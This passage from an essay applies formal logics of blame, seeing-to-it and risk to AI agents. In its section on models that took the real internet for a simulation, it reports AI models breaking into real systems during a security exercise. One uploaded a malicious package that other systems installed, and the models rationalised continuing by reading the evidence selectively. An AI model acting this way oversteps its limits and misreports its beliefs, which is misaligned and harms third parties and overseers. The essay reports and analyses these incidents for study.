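3. Take any initial state α and the play from α that Lemma 36 already provides. Apply Lemma 34 to it, with A as the coalition, ⊥ as the formula and any complete profile δ as the votes. The result is a play with profile δ, from a state that all agents together cannot tell apart from α.
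4. The construction treats states that all agents together cannot tell apart as the same state. The new play therefore starts at α, and δ has an outcome there.

This is not circular, because neither the proof of Lemma 34 nor that of the truth lemma uses Lemma 36. The printed proof therefore proves completeness for a wider class of games, in which some profiles may have no outcome. The gap does not affect who is to blame in any particular game, because Definition 3 determines that. But anyone who programs the axioms into a theorem prover should add the ninth axiom.

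The typeset journal article may differ from the accepted manuscript. The article's entry in the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical publications, lists no erratum. Naumov and Tao cite the article in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* (2021) without mentioning a correction. In their 2023 article, they keep the rule that every profile has an outcome, because they find it unclear whether ending a game should count as preventing a harm, causing it or something worse.

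### What completeness leaves open

The logic is decidable if a procedure can determine in finite time whether any given formula is true in every play of every game. Naumov and Tao prove nothing about whether it is decidable or how much computation such a procedure would need.

With the ninth axiom, completeness provides half of a procedure for deciding whether a formula is always true. A computer can generate proofs one after another and will eventually find a proof of any formula that is always true. If the formula is not always true, the search never ends. One way to supply the other half would be to show that every such formula fails in some finite game. A second search, through finite games, would then find a counterexample. The game in the completeness proof does not show this, because it has infinitely many actions, one for each formula.

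There are decidability results for related logics, but they don't settle whether Naumov and Tao's 2020 logic is decidable. Naumov and Tao cite 2014 work by Lorini, Longin and Mayor, who studied decidability for a logic of responsibility but gave no axioms for it. The risk logic of Gladyshev and colleagues is decidable.

### Blame and "seeing to it"

Later work clarified what the language of blame can express. Naumov and Tao compare blame with *seeing to it* that something happens, written ST_a φ. Agent *a* sees to φ if two conditions hold:

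- φ is true in every play in which *a* takes the same action from a state it cannot tell apart from the actual one.
- φ is false in at least one play from such a state.

In other words, *a* knew that its action would guarantee φ, and did not already know that φ would happen anyway.

Their example is an execution by firing squad. If all the rifles are loaded and everyone fires, no shooter is individually blamable, because the others would have killed the prisoner anyway. But each shooter sees to the death, since each knows that their own shot guarantees it. If one rifle has a blank cartridge and nobody knows which, no shooter is individually blamable or sees to the death. The 2020 definition makes the whole squad blamable in both cases, because the prisoner would have lived if nobody had fired, and no smaller group could be sure of saving him.

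For single agents, blame is definable from seeing to it:

B_a φ ≡ φ ∧ ST_a ¬ST_a ¬φ

An agent is blamable for φ if φ happened and the agent saw to it that it did not see to ¬φ, written ST_a ¬ST_a ¬φ. Suppose φ happened. Then the agent's action did not guarantee ¬φ, and the same is true of that action in every state the agent could not rule out, so the first condition for the outer ST_a holds. The second condition requires a play from one of those states in which the agent does see to ¬φ. Such a play exists exactly when the agent had an action that it knew would prevent φ, which is the know-how condition. Cui and Naumov (2023) note in *Responsibility in Infinite Games* that philosophers have studied ST_a ¬ST_a ¬φ under the names "forbearing" and "refraining".

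Seeing to it cannot be defined in terms of blame, even with the knowledge operator. Naumov and Tao prove this with two games in which Alice is the only agent and has three actions. Action *a* guarantees *p*, and action *c* may or may not lead to *p*. Action *b* works like *a* in the first game and like *c* in the second. Suppose Alice chooses *b* and *p* happens. She saw to *p* in the first game but not in the second, yet the same formulas about knowledge and blame are true of this play in both games. Blame depends on whether the agent had a way to prevent the outcome, not on what her choice made certain, and Alice had no way to prevent *p* in either game.

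This limits the 2020 language too. In that article, Naumov and Tao sketch a separate operator for being blamable for *intentionally* achieving φ. For a single agent, it has the same definition as seeing to it, so K and B cannot express it. The 2023 article includes the same definability results and adds a sound and complete set of axioms for seeing to it and individual knowledge. Its definition of blame in terms of seeing to it does not cover minimal coalitions.

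The definition also depends on everyone acting only once. Cui and Naumov consider games that can go on forever, with no uncertainty about the state. In one of them, agent *a* can end the game at once with *p* false. If *a* does not, *b* and *a* take turns, and each can either end the game with *p* true or pass. Agent *a* could have prevented *p* on the first move, so *a* is counterfactually responsible for every ending where *p* is true. But *a* sees to *p* only in the endings that *a* brings about. Formulas about counterfactual responsibility cannot distinguish these from the endings that *b* brings about, so seeing to it is not definable from counterfactual responsibility. They use a second game to show that counterfactual responsibility is not definable from seeing to it either. *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (2025) proves that neither form is definable from the other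 in extensive-form games, where agents act in sequence.

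## Where the test gives doubtful verdicts for AI agents

The know-how condition excuses an agent who does not know how to avert a danger, as with the driver at the intersection, but not one who does not know the danger exists, as with Kurt and the lunch.

### Ignorance of the danger

The philosopher Rik Peels imagines a father who gives his daughter a piece of chocolate. A maniac has poisoned it, but the father has no reason to suspect this, and Peels thinks the father is not blameworthy at all. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) uses the case to introduce a logic of the kind of ignorance that excuses.

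An AI agent can be in the same position. Suppose, to invent a case, that an agent tests web forms for a living. It takes a live website for a test copy and submits a made-up emergency, and a real ambulance sets off for nothing. The game has the same four plays as the father's:

| Initial state | Action | Father | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | go ahead | the daughter eats poison (the actual play) | a real ambulance sets off (the actual play) |
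| dangerous | hold back | no harm | no harm |
| harmless | go ahead | no harm | no harm |
| harmless | hold back | no harm | no harm |

Neither can tell the two states apart, but holding back prevents the harm in both, so each is blamable.

Under the test, an agent with an option that is safe in every initial state is blamable for the harm whenever it happens, whatever the agent knew. AI agents usually have such an option, because they can decline to act. The knowledge condition will therefore rarely make a difference for harms that they cause by acting.

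Describing the father as certain that the chocolate is fine doesn't help, because the logic cannot represent his false belief. Under the Truth axiom, an agent can know only what is true, and the logic has no separate way to represent belief.

Peels also considers a father who has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in his neighbourhood. He notices that his bar is open, remembers that the family often leaves bars open, and gives it to his daughter anyway. Peels thinks this father acts recklessly and is blameworthy, though less so than if he had known about the poison.

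Naumov and Tao's operator for being blamable for *intentionally* achieving φ, Int_C φ, might separate these cases. For a single agent it works like seeing to it, so the agent must have known that its action would guarantee φ. This is true of a father who knows about the poison but not of one who doesn't, since for all he knew the chocolate was harmless.

| What the father knew | Peels's view | Blamable (B) | Blamable for doing it intentionally (Int) |
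|---|---|---|---|
| he had no hint of poison | not blameworthy | yes | no |
| he had heard the warning | partly blameworthy | yes | no |
| he knew | more blameworthy | yes | yes |

Neither operator distinguishes the father who had no hint from the one who had heard the warning. No formula of the logic could distinguish them by what they knew, because both have the same two indistinguishable states. Int is also too lenient in other cases, such as that of a sniper who aims to kill but might miss. He does not guarantee the death, so under Int he is not blamable for achieving it intentionally, even if he hits.

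Peels explains the difference between the fathers by their kinds of ignorance. A person is *deeply* ignorant of something that never crossed his mind, and *disbelievingly* ignorant of something he took to be false. Someone who leaves the question open, like the father who heard the news, has *suspending* ignorance. Peels holds that only deep and disbelieving ignorance can excuse a person fully.

Kubyshkina and colleagues express this with an operator I. An agent is excusably ignorant of φ if φ is true in the actual world but not in any other world the agent considers possible. Statements can be true, false or neither in a world, and "neither" represents a matter the agent has never thought about. The father who had no hint considers no other world in which the chocolate is poisoned, so he is excusably ignorant. A public announcement, like the news report, can add such a world and remove the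 excuse.

Their logic has no actions, so it cannot replace the blame test. One could combine the two by withdrawing blame from an agent that was excusably ignorant of the danger. This would excuse the father who had no hint of the danger and still blame the one who had heard the warning. But Peels's view may also excuse less than the 2020 test in some cases. The nurse who doesn't know the code to the safe has suspending ignorance about which code is right, which on his account seems to give her only a partial excuse, while the test excuses her completely. A defender of Peels could reply that she did all she could and so needs no excuse.

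### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

Applying either operator to a real AI system requires deciding which situations the system could tell apart. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which its AI model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. An assessment Anthropic had published a month earlier looks closely at what the models took to be real in four more serious incidents. In each, the prompt gave Claude a security exercise and said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real systems.

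One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, the company regretted basing such strong claims on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the model interpreted the evidence selectively, in favour of carrying on.

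Part of the support for this view comes from showing separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the copies interpreted 79% of it as signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had interpreted only 1% of it that way.

Mythos 5 is blamable for the upload because it could have stopped. Whether it is also blamable for uploading the package *intentionally* depends on what "cannot tell apart" means. If the phrase refers to the information an agent has, the model could probably tell the real internet from a simulation, which would make the upload intentional. If it refers to what the agent concludes from that information, the model may not have been able to tell them apart. The logic doesn't separate these readings, because its agents draw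 every conclusion that follows from what they know.

Anthropic also edited the transcript to see whether the mistake explained the behaviour. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although it stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. This weakens the excuse even if the belief was sincere. Under Peels's definition, a person must be blameless *because of* his ignorance, and a model that would have gone ahead anyway does not seem to qualify.

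Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, partly because the company shared the fictional target's name. Peels would classify this as ignorance of an obligation. This ignorance does not change the 2020 verdict, because leaving the company alone was safe whether or not the attack was authorised.

Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption. By contrast, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped attacking when it realised its error. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking. An excuse for unawareness would have to exclude agents that could easily have checked but chose not to. A one-step game cannot represent that choice,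 because it fixes what each agent can tell apart before the agent's only move.

### Risk

The 2020 games do not record how likely each possible outcome of an action is. Gladyshev and colleagues show with two examples that this omission can make the test too lenient or too strict.

In one example, an AI health adviser chooses a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. The risk of death is 55% with treatment A, 30% with B and 10% with C. If the adviser picks A and the patient dies, the adviser is not blamable under the test, because no treatment was certain to save the patient.

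The second example is a self-driving car on a motorway with a 0.001% risk of an accident. It can keep its speed and leave the risk unchanged, speed up and raise it to 0.005%, or stop in a car park and remove it. If the car keeps its speed and has an accident, it is blamable, because it knew that parking would have prevented one. If it speeds up and nothing happens, it is not blamable for anything.

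Gladyshev and colleagues had an earlier definition to build on, which holds a group responsible if it let a risk exceed a fixed threshold and could have kept it at or below that level. For a single agent, this is the 2020 test with "the risk was above the threshold" as the harmful statement. They object that the law on endangerment usually sets no such number, and propose two definitions without one:

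- **Not minimising the risk:** for some number r, the probability of φ is at least r after the group has acted, but the group had an action profile that every member knew would make it lower than r.
- **Increasing the risk:** for some number r, the probability of φ was r before the group acted and is higher afterwards, but the group had an action profile that every member knew would keep it at r or below.

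Both definitions also require that no proper subset of the group had such a profile, but neither requires φ to happen. Under the first definition, the grandfather in the Muscoy case would be responsible for leaving his gun out even if the girl had lived, which fits the charge of child endangerment.

| Choice | Blamable if the harm happens (2020) | Did not minimise the risk | Increased the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
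| treatment A (55%) | no | yes | no |
| treatment B (30%) | no | yes | no |
| treatment C (10%) | no | no | no |
| keep speed (0.001%) | yes | yes | no |
| speed up (0.005%) | yes | yes | yes |
| park (0%) | no harm possible | no | no |

Each definition gives a poor verdict in the other's example. A car that must minimise risk can never stay on the road, and an adviser that only has to avoid increasing risk may choose the worst treatment. Gladyshev and colleagues accept this. They regard the logic as their main contribution and let the modeller choose a definition for each setting.

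The first definition also allows a group and a smaller part of it to be responsible for the same thing. It therefore has no counterpart to the 2020 Minimality axiom, by which a group is not blamable for something if a smaller part of it is. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% if nobody acts, 30% if only the doctor acts, 40% if only the nurse acts and 10% if both do. If neither acts, the doctor and the nurse are each responsible, as we can see by setting r to 50%. The pair is also responsible, because only the two together could have brought the risk below 30%.

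These definitions also do not excuse the father who had no hint of poison. He failed to minimise the risk of poisoning, because he knew that withholding the chocolate would reduce it to zero. The probabilities in the model are chances that an action leads to an outcome, but his excuse depends on how likely the danger should have seemed to him.

The risk logic has a complete set of axioms. It is decidable because any formula that is true in some model is also true in a model below a certain size, which depends on the formula, so a computer can search all models up to that size. Checking a formula in a given model takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. But the formulas for group responsibility can be very long, because "there is an action profile" abbreviates an "or" over all the group's profiles, and their number grows exponentially with the size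 of the group.

### Decisions in several steps

By nesting operators, Gladyshev and colleagues can also describe responsibility over two steps, or any other fixed number. The 2020 article has a short discussion of games with several steps, built around a game with this structure (the story is invented):

1. An AI agent notices a leak. It can ask an operator to unlock a valve or do nothing, in which case the room floods.
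2. The operator can unlock the valve or refuse. If he refuses, the room floods.
3. The agent can close the unlocked valve, which prevents the flood, or leave it open.

Suppose the agent asks, the operator unlocks the valve, and the agent leaves it open. At the start, the agent had no strategy to prevent the flood, because the operator might have refused. If we treat whole plans as single actions and apply the 2020 test, the agent is therefore not blamable, but the agent and the operator are blamable as a pair, although the operator did everything he could.

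Naumov and Tao think the agent is to blame because, in the middle of the game, it had an opportunity to prevent the outcome. To fix the test, they also look at *subgames*, the parts of the game that remain after some moves. In the subgame that begins with step 3, the agent alone could prevent the flood.

In their 2025 paper on responsibility gaps, Naumov and Tao develop this idea for procedures that end in "yes" or "no". If everyone can see all earlier moves, an agent is responsible for the answer if, at some point, it had a strategy to guarantee the opposite answer. They then add uncertainty, starting with drawing straws, which candidates in Northumberland used in 2017 to settle a tied council election. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. One of his two choices would have changed the result, but he didn't know which, so Naumov and Tao do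 not hold him responsible. Alice knows which straw is which but cannot control what Bob picks. People presumably draw straws because nobody is then individually responsible for the result.

Naumov and Tao show that the obvious way to add knowledge, requiring know-how at every step, is too strict for an agent that will lose track of where it is and later recover. In their example, the agent knows where it is and has an action that will leave it "confused", unable to tell which of two points it has reached. No single action is right at both. But at the point it would actually reach, every action leads to a third point, where it will again know what to do. Naumov and Tao think that such an agent knows from the start how to get the answer "yes": it should let itself become confused, take any action, and then act on what it knows once it has recovered.

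Their definition therefore collects the points from which an agent knows how to reach an answer by three rules:

1. Every endpoint with that answer belongs to the set.
2. A point belongs if one action of the agent leads into the set both from there and from every point the agent cannot distinguish from it, whatever the others do.
3. A point belongs if *every* action of the agent there leads into the set.

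An agent is *epistemically responsible* for an answer if the actual path went through a point in the agent's set for the opposite answer. The third rule, which covers the confused agent, cannot make agents responsible for things they never knew how to avoid. At the last point on the path that belongs to the set, the agent's next move led out of the set, so the third rule doesn't apply there and the second must. The agent therefore had an action there that it knew would work, and it chose another.

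This confusion cannot arise if agents remember everything they have seen and done. Naumov and Tao allow for forgetting because some procedures require it, such as when a judge tells a jury to ignore a witness. An AI agent that loses its notes partway through a task could be in a similar position.

The definition also covers some agents that choose not to find something out. Suppose the nurse at the safe could have phoned a colleague for the code. Phoning would work whichever code is correct, because she would then know what to enter. By the second rule, she is responsible if she guesses instead and the patient is harmed. But the web agent in the invented case is responsible whether it checked the site carefully or not at all, because it could have safely held back at every point.

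### Procedures that always leave someone responsible

Naumov and Tao use these definitions to ask which procedures have no responsibility gap, meaning that every possible result has at least one individual responsible for it. They find that, under perfect information, these are exactly the "elected dictatorships". A *dictator* at some point in a procedure is an agent that can guarantee "yes" from there and can also guarantee "no". In an elected dictatorship, every path through the procedure passes a point with a dictator, though different paths can have different dictators.

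One direction of the proof is easy, since a dictator could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever answer came out. For the other direction, suppose that there is no gap but that some path has no dictator. At the first point on that path where any agent can guarantee an answer, say that Ann can guarantee "yes". She cannot also guarantee "no". The procedure can then continue so that she can always guarantee "yes" but never "no". Nobody else can guarantee "no" while Ann can guarantee "yes". The answer is therefore "yes" and nobody could ever have prevented it, which contradicts the assumption that there is no gap.

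In one of the paper's examples, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret majority. The dean is a dictator at the start, so there is no responsibility gap. But the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, and its members are not, because none of them can settle the vote alone. A company that delegates decisions to a group of AI agents could close the gap in the same way, without making any of the agents individually responsible.

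Under imperfect information, a procedure has no gap if every path has a dictator who *knows how* to guarantee each answer, but some procedures without such dictators have no gap either. If there is no gap, every path has an agent that knows how to guarantee one answer and has a strategy for the other, though it may not know that strategy. A procedure can meet this second condition and still have a gap. Suppose Bob can also concede the election instead of drawing a straw. He then knows how to lose and has a way to win that he doesn't know, yet if he draws the losing straw, nobody is responsible for his defeat.

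The results also depend on there being only two answers. Naumov and Tao describe a procedure with "maybe" as a third answer that has no gap and no dictator. In it, one agent can prevent any particular answer, but nobody can guarantee one.

Even with two answers, a designer who needs someone to be responsible for only one of them can avoid dictatorship, because the theorem requires someone to be responsible for "yes" and someone for "no". In the missile procedure, nobody is a dictator, yet a launch never leaves a responsibility gap because the President and both officers could each have stopped it. If launching is the only outcome that calls for blame, it is enough that somebody always has a veto and knows how to use it.
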